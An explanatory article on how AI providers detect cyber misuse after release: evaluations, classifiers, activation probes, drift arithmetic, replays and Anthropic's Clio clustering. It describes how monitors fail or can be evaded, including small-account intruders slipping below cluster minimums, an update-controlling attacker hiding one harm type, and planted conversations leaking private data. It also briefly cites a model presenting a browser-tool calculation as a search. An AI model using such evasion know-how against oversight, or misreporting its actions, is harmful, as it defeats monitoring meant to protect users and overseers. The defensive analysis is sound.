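# Detecting changes in AI cyber behaviour after release: usage telemetry, misuse classifiers and account-level detection

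## From pre-release tests to deployed use

Before releasing a new model, companies that build large AI models test how well it can hack. They keep monitoring it after release, because users bring tools and targets that no test included and keep trying for longer than any test did. The provider's records of this use, called telemetry, consist of the content of conversations, the tool calls through which a model runs commands or opens files, metadata such as the account and the time, and the scores that automated detectors assign to all of these.

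A cyber misuse classifier is an automated system that judges whether a request, reply or session seeks or gives harmful help with hacking. This is hard mainly because so much security work is dual use, meaning it serves both attackers and defenders. A company scanning its own code for flaws may type the same words as a criminal scanning that code.

### What a cyber evaluation measures

A cyber evaluation gives a model a hacking task in a closed environment and measures how far the model gets. In a capture-the-flag task, the model must exploit a weakness in one target to retrieve a hidden string of text. In a cyber range, which is a simulated network, it must complete a long chain of steps across several machines. In an exploit-writing task, it is given a flaw in real software and must write working code that takes advantage of it.

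The results are success rates or counts of steps. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that Anthropic's model had a 73% success rate on expert-level challenges. In a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours, the model took full control in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for that company's most capable broadly released model, describes an exploit-writing benchmark of 41 known flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. The model receives the source code, the patch and debugging tools, and a grader checks off up to 16 stages, from reaching the flawed code to running code of the model's choosing. The score pools five attempts at each flaw.

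Each of these figures holds for one set of conditions. A token is a fragment of text a few characters long, and a token budget caps how much text a model may process on a task. AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens on the easier challenges, 50 million on the harder ones and 100 million on the network, where performance was still climbing at the limit. Results also depend on the scaffold, which is the code, tools and instructions built around a model that let it act over many steps. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that its 2.5-million-token cap and simple scaffold understate what models can do; AISI keeps them so that it can compare models over time. A footnote reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six longest tasks in the suite under the cap, and that without the cap it also solved the sixth on every attempt. A later version of Mythos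 Preview, under the same name, took over the simulated network in six of ten attempts, compared with three for the earlier version.

Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's best performance, and weak elicitation lowers scores. Other test conditions raise them. AISI's ranges, for example, have no active defenders and do not penalise a model for setting off alarms. Astra scored 100% on the V8 benchmark, but OpenAI suspects that exposure to old vulnerabilities inflated the result. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different one and used it to get in.

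Test results also depend on which configuration the evaluators used. OpenAI gives vetted defenders a more permissive configuration called Daybreak Blue. On tasks that ask for a proof-of-concept exploit (code that demonstrates that a flaw is real), Astra completed 2.4% without Daybreak Blue and 92% with it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) labels its charted benchmark results as obtained with Daybreak Blue access, which most customers lack. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that independent testers could not fully evaluate Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 because the public model refused some of their test prompts or passed them to a weaker model.

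A test measures evaluated capability, which is what a model achieved with a stated scaffold, budget and set of tools. Realized capability is what users achieve with the model after release, and it can be higher or lower than the tested figure. Providers have test reports on evaluated capability and usage records of realized capability. What can the usage records show that the tests did not?

### The path of one request

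Suppose a developer uses a coding agent that reaches a model through a provider's programming interface (API). She asks the agent to find out whether a file parser in her own product mishandles malformed input, and to write a test that proves it. Anthropic and OpenAI have both described the checks they apply to such a request, but they say less about what they store. The description here of what is recorded at each step is therefore partly inferred from what that step needs to work.

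Before the model processes a request, the provider knows which customer sent it, through which product, with what level of access and under what data storage terms. A customer may serve thousands of people, and OpenAI lets such customers attach a safety identifier to their traffic so that it can trace behaviour to one end user. If a customer omits the identifier, all those people may look like one account.

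Classifiers then check the request. Anthropic runs them on every user request to Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. At OpenAI, a fast classifier checks only whether a message touches on a sensitive domain. If it does, the message goes to a second, slower model trained to reason about the safety policy. The provider can store a score, a category and whether the message reached the second stage. The developer's request could well reach it, because it mentions malformed input and proof.

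While the model writes, a small classifier called a probe, which needs little compute, may monitor the model's internal activations instead of its text. OpenAI uses such classifiers in higher-risk settings. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the stream of text to the user while a separate check determines whether to block the reply or let it continue. This step adds the reply, the probe's score and any pause to the record.

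The agent also opens the parser's source, compiles it, runs a test, reads the error and tries again, perhaps hundreds of times. The scaffold carries out each tool call, often on the developer's own machine, and sends the result back as new input. The provider therefore sees the commands and the returned output, but not what else happens on that machine. It may also have trouble telling which calls belong together. Some requests to OpenAI's API carry no lasting conversation identifier, so the company's monitor for unauthorized agent actions cannot join them into one sequence.

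The output check can stop a reply, or another model can take over. When a classifier fires on Fable 5, an Opus model, from a less capable line, may answer instead, which Anthropic calls fallback. The log then has to record which model replied. Otherwise, an analyst could attribute the Opus model's answers to Fable 5 and misjudge what Fable 5 had done.

After replying, the provider stores the exchange for as long as the contract allows and can analyse it more slowly. The exception is customers with zero data retention, whose prompts and outputs are not kept after the reply. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes hierarchical summarization, which condenses single interactions into summaries and then searches those summaries for signs of misuse across an account. The company uses it to detect potentially harmful cyber activity, among other things, because some misuse is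 visible only when many interactions are viewed together.

An account that crosses a risk threshold at OpenAI gets a deeper automated review and, in certain cases, a human review. The company may then add monitoring, apply stricter blocking, invite the user to apply for trusted access, restrict the model's cyber capabilities, or suspend or ban the account. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company's investigators also try to identify who was behind the activity. They ban the accounts and use what they learn to update the classifiers. Human reviewers' verdicts are often the closest a provider has to ground truth, the independently established fact of whether a case was harmful. But reviewers mostly see cases that a detector, partner or tip has flagged. A session that raised no flag may never be reviewed, whether it was the developer's or an attacker's.

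### How the layers arrived

Providers developed their monitoring of deployed models over about two years. Anthropic's *Clio* (December 2024) introduced an early tool for studying traffic without analysts reading conversations. Clio uses a Claude model to extract the topic of each conversation, group similar conversations and describe the groups. Analysts see only groups above a minimum size. The first published analysis covered a million conversations. Clio also exposed errors in Anthropic's existing classifiers, which had occasionally mistaken programming questions about security or networking for hacking attempts. At that stage, Anthropic did not use Clio's findings to trigger automatic enforcement.

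By August 2025 the company was publishing threat intelligence reports on the most severe misuse it had found. Its classifiers already worked in real time. If there were signs that a user wanted malware, for example, the system could give the model extra instructions to steer its answer.

Developers adopted stricter blocking and graded access in 2026 as their models grew stronger. In February, OpenAI released the first model it treated as "High" in cyber capability under its own safety framework. It added activation classifiers for cyber abuse with GPT-5.6. For Fable 5, Anthropic widened the safety margin, the range of probably harmless requests that a classifier is deliberately set to block. In September, Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that Astra's most advanced cyber features would go to a small group of testers. On October 6, Anthropic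 replaced its single level of verified access with three. Its *Cyber Verification Program* reserves offensive testing for approved organizations, which can each have up to 75 users in the middle tier and 25 in the highest.

These changes complicate any comparison over time. A provider may block a request for exploit code from an ordinary account today but answer it from a verified one, and a year ago it may have answered both. The records would differ even though the users asked for the same thing.

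### Request, session, account

A detector can assess requests, sessions or accounts. A request is one message with its reply. A session is the series of messages and tool calls that make up one piece of work. An account covers everything done by one user or under a linked group of accounts.

The developer's request for a test that crashes a parser is ambiguous when read alone. Her session is less ambiguous because it shows her own code and ends in a patch, and months of similar work on the account would settle most remaining doubt. More context can also show that requests that look harmless separately are harmful together. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes users who combine permissible steps across sessions, accounts and products into a harmful workflow. In September 2024, Clio detected a similar case outside hacking, in which a network of automated accounts was producing spam to manipulate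 search engines, though no single conversation broke the rules.

An error rate means little unless the reader knows what is being counted. Even if a classifier wrongly flags only 1% of harmless requests, a security engineer who sends a thousand of them in a month can expect about ten false flags.

### Counting a detector's errors

Suppose a provider handles 100,000 sessions in a week and someone knows which 100 of them are harmful. The numbers are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any detector.

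| | Truly harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The base rate is the share of all sessions that are harmful, here 100 of 100,000, or 0.1%. Recall is the share of harmful sessions that the detector flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless sessions that it flags, here 999 of 99,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged sessions that are harmful, here 90 of 1,089, or about 8%. About eleven of every twelve flagged sessions are therefore harmless, despite the high recall and low false-positive rate. Precision is low because the base rate is low, so 1% of the 99,900 harmless sessions is far more than 90% of the 100 harmful ones.

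If harmful sessions become ten times as common, at 1,000 in 100,000, the same detector flags 900 of them along with 990 harmless ones, for a total of 1,890. If harmful sessions instead stay at 100, but a new coding feature attracts legitimate security work that resembles hacking and raises the false-positive rate from 1% to 1.8%, the total is 1,888. The two cases look the same on a chart of weekly flags, but a reviewer who opened twenty flagged sessions at random would find about nine or ten harmful ones in the first case and about one in the second.

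## Four kinds of drift and how to tell them apart

Drift is a change over time between what evaluators tested and what happens in deployment, or in the instrument that measures it. More attacks and an influx of legitimate security work are both forms of drift, and they can look the same on a chart of flags. The term covers four kinds of change, each easiest to define by what an analyst must hold fixed to see it.

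| Kind of drift | Hold fixed | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Usage drift | The model and the detector | Who uses the model, and for what |
| Behaviour drift | The request and the conversation before it | The model's replies and tool calls |
| Outcome drift | The kind of user and the task | What those users achieve |
| Instrument drift | The stored record of a session | The score or flag the detector gives it |

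"The model" here means everything a provider serves under one name, including the weights, the tools and the system prompt (the provider's standing instructions). A provider can therefore cause behaviour drift by rewriting the system prompt, without any retraining.

### Hard cases

Suppose a provider launches a coding product and thousands of security professionals sign up. They ask the model to find memory errors and write code showing that the errors can be exploited. This is usage drift, since neither the model nor the detector has changed. The false-positive rate still rises, because more of the harmless traffic now resembles an attack. The detector would give any of last month's sessions the same score as before, which distinguishes this case from instrument drift.

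Other changes may happen on the same day. If the coding product has its own system prompt, a question may get a different answer there than in the chat window, which is behaviour drift. An analyst can check by sending identical questions through both. Coding sessions are also long, and Kramár, Engels and colleagues found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) that cyber misuse probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones.

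Attackers change their requests too. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a detector to catch jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. They used the first month of a ten-month collection from 2023 and did not update the detector afterwards. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. This is usage drift again, but here it lowers recall.

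Outcome drift is the hardest to see in telemetry because the provider often has to guess what happened to the target. A user might give an unchanged model a better scaffold or a larger token budget and complete an intrusion that used to stall halfway. The model would still respond to each input as it did before, so its behaviour has not drifted, but realized capability has increased. AISI saw this in the laboratory when GPT-5.5 solved one more long task on every attempt after the token cap was removed. Outcomes can also get worse for attackers, for instance when software vendors patch the flaws they were exploiting.

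Better detection can be mistaken for a change in what users achieve. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) report in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* that the share of banned cyber accounts they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56% from the first half of a year to the second, but they acknowledge that improved detection may have contributed.

One kind of drift can also cause another, as when a change in the instrument changes the behaviour customers see. If Anthropic made its classifiers stricter, more requests to Fable 5 would fall back to an Opus model, and customers would get weaker answers to the same questions.

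### What a flag count can show

Every flag comes either from a harmful conversation that the detector caught or from a harmless one that it flagged by mistake. This gives an identity:

**flag rate = base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate**

If 100 of one million conversations are harmful, a detector with 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate catches 90 of them and wrongly flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones, for a total of about 1,090 flags. The table changes one or two of these terms at a time.

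| Scenario | Correct flags | False flags | Total | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting point | 90 | 1,000 | 1,090 | |
| Misuse doubles | 180 | 1,000 | 1,180 | +8% |
| False-positive rate rises to 0.15% | 90 | 1,500 | 1,590 | +46% |
| Misuse doubles, recall falls to 45% | 90 | 1,000 | 1,090 | 0% |
| Misuse doubles, false-positive rate falls to 0.09% | 180 | 900 | 1,080 | −1% |

Doubling real misuse adds only 90 flags to a count of 1,090, while a rise of one-twentieth of a percentage point in the false-positive rate adds 500 and could be mistaken for a surge in misuse. For misuse alone to add 500 flags, the number of harmful conversations would have to rise from 100 to about 656. If flags arise independently, that count has a standard deviation of about 33 from chance alone, so an extra 90 flags would stand out only if everything else stayed the same.

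A flag count can therefore rise because of a change in traffic volume or in any of the three terms on the right of the identity, so a rise alone does not show that misuse increased. A flat or falling count is no reassurance either, as the last two rows of the table show. Reading a random sample of flagged conversations helps, but a rise in correct flags could still come from more attacks or from better recall.

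### A probe that nobody touched

A provider can cause instrument drift without editing the instrument. For example, a probe takes the model's internal activations as input, so a model update can change that input for the same prompt, even though the probe's weights and threshold (the score at which it raises a flag) stay the same.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), froze the probes, then altered the models and measured how the probes' AUROC changed. AUROC is the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. Storing the model's weights or activations at lower numerical precision, which makes it cheaper to run, lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning, or further training on new examples, did so in at least 43% of cases, depending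 on the method. Duan concludes that fine-tuning should trigger a recheck of the probe by default.

However, AUROC does not depend on the threshold. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the ranking of harmful and harmless prompts stays the same, but more harmless prompts cross the threshold. Shire and Kim (2026) measured performance at the threshold in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*.

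They used 16 pairs of public models, each an earlier version and its successor, from families including Mistral, Llama, Gemma and Qwen. No model had more than 9 billion parameters. They trained a linear probe on the earlier model to separate harmful from benign prompts, and set its threshold to flag 1% of the benign ones. They then ran the same prompts through the successor with the same probe and threshold. Each result is an average over five versions of the probe and 1,000 random splits of the benign prompts into one part for setting the threshold and another for testing it. They also tested two of the pairs on a second dataset, which brings the total to 18 results.

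Shire and Kim say a probe "fails closed" if its false-positive rate at least doubles, and "fails open" if the rate falls by half or more. Their first nine results mostly compare a base model with the version trained to follow instructions, and the probe failed closed in eight of them. The other nine mostly concern updates to models that already followed instructions, which is closer to what a provider does after release. In those, the probe failed closed in two, failed open in one and did neither in six.

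The false-positive rate rose most when Mistral-7B became an instruction-following model, from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC slipped from 0.917 to 0.911. Recall also rose, from 40% to 79%, because the update raised both harmful and harmless scores. A related test, which would be of particular concern to security professionals, used 250 safe prompts written to sound dangerous. The share flagged by a probe on one of the model's middle layers rose from 5% to 48%.

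The only case of failing open was the update of Mistral-7B-Instruct from v0.1 to v0.2. Recall fell from 74% to 37%, and the false-positive rate fell to about a twentieth of its previous level. On a chart of weekly flags, this would look like a decline in misuse. AUROC changed by less than half a percentage point, and none of the 18 probes would have counted as stale under Duan's criteria.

Shire and Kim propose a check that needs no newly labelled data. The provider keeps the benign prompts that it used to set the threshold. After an update, it runs them through the new model and the old probe, and compares the mean and standard deviation of their scores before (μ₀, σ₀) and after (μ₁, σ₁). Treating the scores as bell-shaped, it estimates how the share above the threshold T has changed:

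**estimated ratio = P(Z ≥ (T − μ₁)/σ₁) ÷ P(Z ≥ (T − μ₀)/σ₀)**

Here Z is a standard normal variable. A ratio of 2 or more, or of 0.5 or less, raises an alarm. A small shift in the mean can be enough to raise one. A threshold that flags 1% of benign prompts sits about 2.33 standard deviations above their mean. If the mean rises by 0.3 standard deviations and the spread stays the same, about 2.1% of prompts cross the threshold. If the mean rises by a full standard deviation, about 9% do.

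Shire and Kim tried the check on 156 combinations of model pair, dataset and layer from the first group of results. It caught 92% of the cases where the false-positive rate had doubled or halved and cleared 90% of the rest. A rule built from Duan's AUROC criteria caught 2%. A standard statistical test for any change in the distribution of scores caught 97%, but cleared only 54% of the harmless cases. Counting how many stored prompts now cross the threshold did about as well as the formula, catching 94% and clearing 89%.

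It is uncertain how far this carries over to a commercial cyber classifier, because the probes looked for harmful prompts in general and the models were small. The researchers also formatted the prompts differently in the two groups of results, so the kind of update may not explain the contrast between them. A separate experiment gives some reason for concern about safety updates in particular. When Shire and Kim fine-tuned one Mistral model on safety data, the false-positive rate missed its target by more than five times as much, on a logarithmic scale, as when they fine-tuned it on general instructions. Each figure comes from a single training run.

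### Fixed references and replays

The most direct way for a provider to test for instrument drift is to keep a fixed reference set of prompts and whole sessions with known labels, and rescore it after every change to the model or the detector. Because the records stay the same, any change in which ones are flagged comes from the instrument. The provider can check the benign records for a change in the false-positive rate and the harmful ones for a change in recall.

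Such a set may have to be large. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, 1,000 benign sessions yield one flag on average, and a rise to 0.15% would yield 1.5. With 100,000 sessions, the same rise would increase the average from 100 flags to 150, which an analyst would almost certainly notice.

If the false-positive rate has changed, the provider can use the stored benign prompts to reset the threshold. In Shire and Kim's first nine results, this brought the rate back to within about 2% of its target. Resetting the threshold does not guarantee that recall will return to its old level. For the Mistral update, recall ended at 35%, down from 40%. The provider also has to keep attackers from tampering with the stored set. When harmful prompts made up 1% of a supposedly benign set of 1,000, the reset threshold rose so far that the probe flagged fewer than 2% of harmful prompts.

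Benign references alone cannot reveal that a detector has lost one category of attack. Shire and Kim tested this by simulating an attacker who controls the model update and wants to hide one type of harm. In three of five runs for one of the three types they tried, detection fell without triggering either their own check or the AUROC rule. A small secret set of labelled harmful prompts revealed the loss, although they designed it after seeing the attack's results.

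A provider can find behaviour drift by replaying old requests through the current model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They cut off past ChatGPT conversations after a user's message, had a new model write the next reply, and used automated graders with fixed instructions to count instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they ran the same graders on real traffic. The study did not cover hacking, but the design suits any behaviour that a grader can recognise.

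It is most useful here for separating two sources of error. The researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment, so any gap between the replay and real GPT-5.4 traffic had to come from the test setup. They also replayed it on conversations from GPT-5.2's deployment, and the gap between the two replays had to come from the change in conversations, which is usage drift.

The test setup caused most of the largest forecast errors. One behaviour was using a browser tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the actual figure was 35.2. An analyst who compared only those two numbers might have concluded that the model's behaviour had changed after release. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect setup, their worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They also found that misbehaviour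 rates often varied more during one model's deployment than between that model and the next, though changes to system prompts complicate the comparison. A provider that compares the week before an update with the week after could easily mistake ordinary variation for an effect of the update.

Replays are weakest for rare behaviour and for agents. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit for rare behaviour in its experiments at about one case in 200,000 messages. Agents are harder to replay because their next step also depends on files and servers that may have since changed or disappeared. The researchers used another model to simulate the tools' responses, then gave a judge model pairs of real and simulated sessions and asked it to identify the real one. The judge initially chose the simulation 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%,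 close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulator had the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only network access.

### Running classifiers side by side and rescoring old traffic

Providers have to update their detectors, and every update makes the new counts hard to compare with earlier ones. Piet and colleagues cut the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3%, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, by retraining their detector every week on its own labels. A provider that did the same would use 52 different versions of its detector in a year.

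To fix this, analysts can run the old and new classifiers on the same live traffic for a while, with only one of them able to block anything. If the old one flags 1,090 of a million conversations and the new one flags 1,590, the difference comes from the classifiers. Analysts can mark the break on the chart, and reviewers can read the conversations where the classifiers disagree to see which is right more often. If the classifier is retrained weekly, running one frozen copy in the background would give the chart a constant baseline, though the copy's recall would decline as attacks changed.

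The comparison is reliable only up to the first block, because a blocked user may rephrase the request or leave, and the rest of the session then depends on which classifier controlled blocking. Probes are also harder to compare because they work on the activations of a particular model. To keep an old probe running unchanged after a model update, the provider has to keep the old model running too and feed it the same prompts.

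Rescoring applies today's classifier to stored traffic, so that the whole period is measured the same way. If flags rose between March and September, but today's classifier flags the same share of traffic in both months, the original rise probably came from a change in the classifier. If the rise survives rescoring, the traffic itself has probably changed, and reviewers still have to work out whether it contains more attacks or more legitimate security work.

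This requires the stored prompts, not just their old scores. Shire and Kim point out that even resetting a threshold requires the prompts, because the updated model has to process them again. For a coding agent, the provider would also need the tool outputs that the model read. Later classifiers can't score conversations the provider has deleted, and customers with zero data retention leave nothing to rescore.

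Deletion can also skew the remaining data. If a provider keeps flagged sessions longer than ordinary ones, a new classifier can drop some of the old flags but cannot add sessions that the old classifier missed, because they have been deleted. Past misuse then looks rarer than it was, and any rise since then looks steeper. A provider can partly avoid this by running the new classifier on ordinary traffic before it is deleted and keeping both sets of scores. That preserves the comparison between those two versions, but a classifier built a year later cannot be run on the deleted text.

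## Analysing traffic in aggregate without reading conversations

Rescoring stored traffic can show whether a known kind of use has become more common, but it can't reveal uses that nobody has built a classifier for. Finding those uses requires reading the traffic itself, but a large provider handles millions of messages a day, and many contain personal details or business secrets. Anthropic's 2024 tool, Clio, uses language models to do that reading.

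### How Clio groups conversations

An analysis starts with a random sample, which Anthropic draws in one of two ways. Sampling whole conversations weights them equally. Sampling the model's replies and then keeping one per conversation favours long conversations, because they contain more replies. The choice could matter for hacking, where the most interesting sessions may run to hundreds of turns. Analysts can also narrow the sample by having a model answer a yes-or-no question about each conversation. Anthropic did this before the 2024 US elections to find conversations about politics, and a question about computer security would work the same way.

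Clio then extracts attributes of each conversation, which Anthropic calls facets. A simple program can compute some facets, such as the number of turns. For others, such as the user's overall request, a small model (originally Claude 3 Haiku) reads the conversation and answers in at most two sentences, under instructions to leave out names and other proper nouns. For the developer testing her own file parser, the answer might be that the user asked for a test of how a parser handles malformed input. It would omit her company, her product and nearly all her code.

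Another model converts each answer into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. Sentences with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. The k-means algorithm then sorts the embeddings into k clusters. It starts with k centre points, assigns each conversation to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats these last two steps until the assignments stop changing. Every conversation ends up in exactly one cluster, even if it resembles no other.

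A larger model, originally Claude 3.5 Sonnet, names and describes each cluster. It compares 50 random summaries from the cluster with the 50 nearest summaries outside it to identify what sets the cluster apart. Because a large sample yields thousands of clusters, Claude also arranges them in a hierarchy. It proposes broader categories for neighbouring clusters, removes duplicate categories, assigns each cluster to the best-fitting one and renames the categories to match their contents. Analysts can browse the result as a tree or a map, and colour the clusters by how fast they are growing or how often a safety classifier flags them.

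Before analysts see anything, Clio discards clusters that contain too few accounts or too few conversations. A model then rates the descriptions of the remaining clusters for privacy, from 1 (identifies an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody). A description can pass with a score of 3, which means it might narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people. Anthropic estimated that processing 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, which is low enough to repeat the analysis often.

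### Accuracy and privacy tests

To test the whole process, Anthropic generated 19,476 conversations in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio summarised and clustered them without being given the topics, then assigned each cluster to one of the 20. It reconstructed the topics with 94% accuracy, against 5% for random guessing, and accuracy was above 92% in every language. On a similar dataset of 18 harmful topics, accuracy fell to 84%. Anthropic attributes the drop partly to overlap between the topics and partly to Claude's evasiveness about harmful material, which also lowered the quality of the test conversations.

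Monitoring for attacks is harder than this test. Each topic in the test had about a thousand conversations, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method would find a topic that appears five times in a million conversations.

Anthropic's staff also compared 200 real conversations with Clio's summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. The main fault was that summaries of long conversations on several topics sometimes omitted requests. When this happened, the model usually kept the more harmful requests, which makes the omissions less of a problem when searching for misuse.

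To assess privacy, Anthropic measured how much identifying information remained after each step in a sample of 5,000 conversations. About 10% of the raw conversations contained information that could identify a person, a small group or an organization. This fell to about 1.5% after the first summaries, and none of the final cluster descriptions scored 3 or below for privacy. These figures depend on the accuracy of the automated auditor, which was right on 98% of 1,237 test examples. Anthropic made the examples containing private information by adding fictional details to real cluster descriptions, so the test did not measure how well the auditor handles attempts to deceive it.

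### What the clusters revealed about classifiers

Anthropic used Clio to look for mistakes in its own safety classifiers. A Claude model rated conversations from a sample of 500,000 on a scale of 1 to 5 for how concerning they were. For each cluster, Anthropic compared the average rating with the share of conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures had a correlation of 0.71. High ratings with few flags suggested that the classifiers had missed misuse in that cluster, while low ratings with many flags suggested false positives.

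The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of conversations in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. They also wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs, combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons creatures, and the programming questions about security and networking mentioned earlier. Those programming questions are the paper's clearest evidence about cyber monitoring, but they are evidence only of false positives. Anthropic did not report a cluster of missed hacking attempts.

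This is little reassurance, because the method compares averages. Suppose a cluster contains 999 harmless conversations about network scripts with an average rating of 1.5, and one intrusion with a rating of 5. The intrusion raises the cluster's average only to 1.5035, which no analyst would notice. The method can find a type of conversation that a classifier repeatedly gets wrong, but it is unlikely to find one missed attack. It also treats Claude's ratings as ground truth. In a check of 200 conversations, those ratings had a rank correlation of 0.84 with ratings by Anthropic's staff.

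### Changes since 2024

Anthropic still uses Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, and has extended it to more kinds of traffic. The usage figures it published in 2024 covered only consumer conversations. In its Economic Index report for January 2026, Anthropic (2026) also analysed transcripts from its own API. A later Anthropic study covered about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 users of its coding agent, Claude Code. By June, Anthropic (2026) was sampling conversations every day, so analysts can follow use by day and hour.

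In spring 2026, Anthropic let outsiders design studies for the first time. Groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models, each wrote their own questions and received aggregated answers drawn from roughly 250,000 conversations. METR's sample of Claude Code conversations spanned the release of a new Claude model so that METR could compare use before and after. The same design could reveal changes in how people use models for security work.

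Clusters are a poor measure of such drift, however. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that two runs on the same data produce different clusters. A cluster of exploit-writing requests could therefore double between spring and autumn because the boundaries between clusters moved, even if behaviour stayed the same. Anthropic recommends measuring how common something is with a classifier that uses fixed categories, then using clusters to explore each category. The model that sorts conversations into those categories also has to stay the same, or changes in the model can be mistaken for changes in behaviour. That conflicts with Anthropic's 2024 plan to keep moving Clio to its latest models.

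Cluster names can also make use look more harmful than it is. Claude is prompted to prefer names that clearly describe harmful behaviour, and Anthropic found that legal guidance could be labelled "uncredentialed legal advice". If Claude is asked to name a problem in every conversation, it will name one every time, however minor. If an analyst asked which attack technique each coding session supported, ordinary scripts would probably end up in clusters with alarming names.

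Errors like these are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. Anthropic had the outside researchers try their questions on WildChat, a public dataset of chats with AI models, where they could check the answers. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and some questions that worked on WildChat gave misleading categories on Claude's traffic.

### The attacker with three accounts

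The minimum cluster size is a more basic problem for detecting attacks. A skilled attacker may need too few accounts to form a cluster, so Clio may miss the attackers who matter most. Anthropic concedes that Clio is not useful for finding rare but possibly very consequential patterns, such as a single instance of extreme misuse.

Suppose an intruder runs 200 sessions from three accounts in a month when the provider handles ten million conversations. A random sample of one million would contain about 20 of those sessions. If the 20 formed their own cluster, any minimum above three accounts per cluster would prevent it from being shown separately. They might also be split among larger clusters. With 5,000 clusters, the average size is 200 conversations, and sessions that the model summarised as debugging a network script or testing a login page would be grouped with those of developers doing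 the same things for legitimate reasons.

The minimum is a privacy rule for research, and Anthropic does not apply it when it investigates abuse. According to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, the company has a separate version of Clio for its safety work, with different rules.

| | Research | Safety investigations |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum accounts and conversations per cluster | Yes | No |
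| Automated privacy audit of clusters | Yes | No |
| Results can be traced to accounts | No | Yes |
| Who sees the results | Analysts and, in some cases, outside researchers or the public | A small number of authorized staff |
| Customers with zero data retention | Excluded | Excluded |

When a cluster looks suspicious in a safety investigation, designated staff can read, in a secure environment, conversations flagged as violations. They then decide whether to act.

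These rules remove one obstacle, because a cluster from three accounts now stays visible, but activity must still reach some volume to form a distinct cluster. In one case, Clio led Anthropic to several accounts reselling access to Claude, but those accounts produced a large amount of traffic. The other two cases of abuse that Anthropic described involved many accounts making similar requests. Even without the minimum, the sample still omits 180 of the intruder's sessions, and k-means can still scatter the other 20 among thousands of similar ones. Anthropic refuses to publish its values of k because they could reveal the volume at which coordinated behaviour would probably not show up as a distinct cluster.

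A provider can lower that threshold by narrowing the sample. If a screening question reduced the ten million conversations to 100,000 about security, the provider could analyse all of them, and the intruder's 200 sessions would make up 0.2% of the data instead of 0.002%. Those sessions would be much more likely to form a visible cluster if the screening model classified them as security work and their summaries resembled each other more than they resembled summaries of a defender's sessions.

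The minimum-size argument therefore applies fully to research and published statistics, but less strongly to safety investigations. The problem is about to get worse in research because Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster to protect privacy.

### Attacks on privacy and formal guarantees

Clio's privacy depends on several imperfect steps that are unlikely to fail together, but Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed in *CLIOPATRA* that an attacker can make them do so. They ran a local copy of Clio on real public chats and added synthetic medical chats as targets. By planting conversations, they could make the cluster descriptions reveal a target's disease. When the copy used Qwen models, the attack gave an answer for 65% of targets, and those answers were nearly always right.

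The attack worked less often on larger samples. With Claude models, and with five of the target's symptoms known in advance, it gave an answer for 26% of targets among 1,000 chats, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. Anthropic's samples are often even larger. Annamalai and colleagues argue that a tool still fails to protect privacy if it exposes even a few people with near certainty.

When Annamalai and colleagues reported the problem, Anthropic acknowledged the risk and described several mitigations it was exploring. It later had privacy specialists at Imperial College London spend two weeks trying to identify users from the clusters of the 2026 pilot. They identified nobody, although they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic considers planting conversations impractical because an outsider would not know a study's question or dates in advance. Annamalai and colleagues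 object that the outside researchers, or people close to them, could know the study's design. The audit does not settle this dispute, because the specialists worked from finished clusters and could not have planted anything in them.

Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee instead. It adds random noise to an analysis so that the result would be almost as likely if any one record were missing. If M is the analysis, D and D′ are datasets that differ in one record, and S is any set of possible results, then

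**P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ**

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. The term δ is a tiny allowance for cases where the first part of the bound fails.

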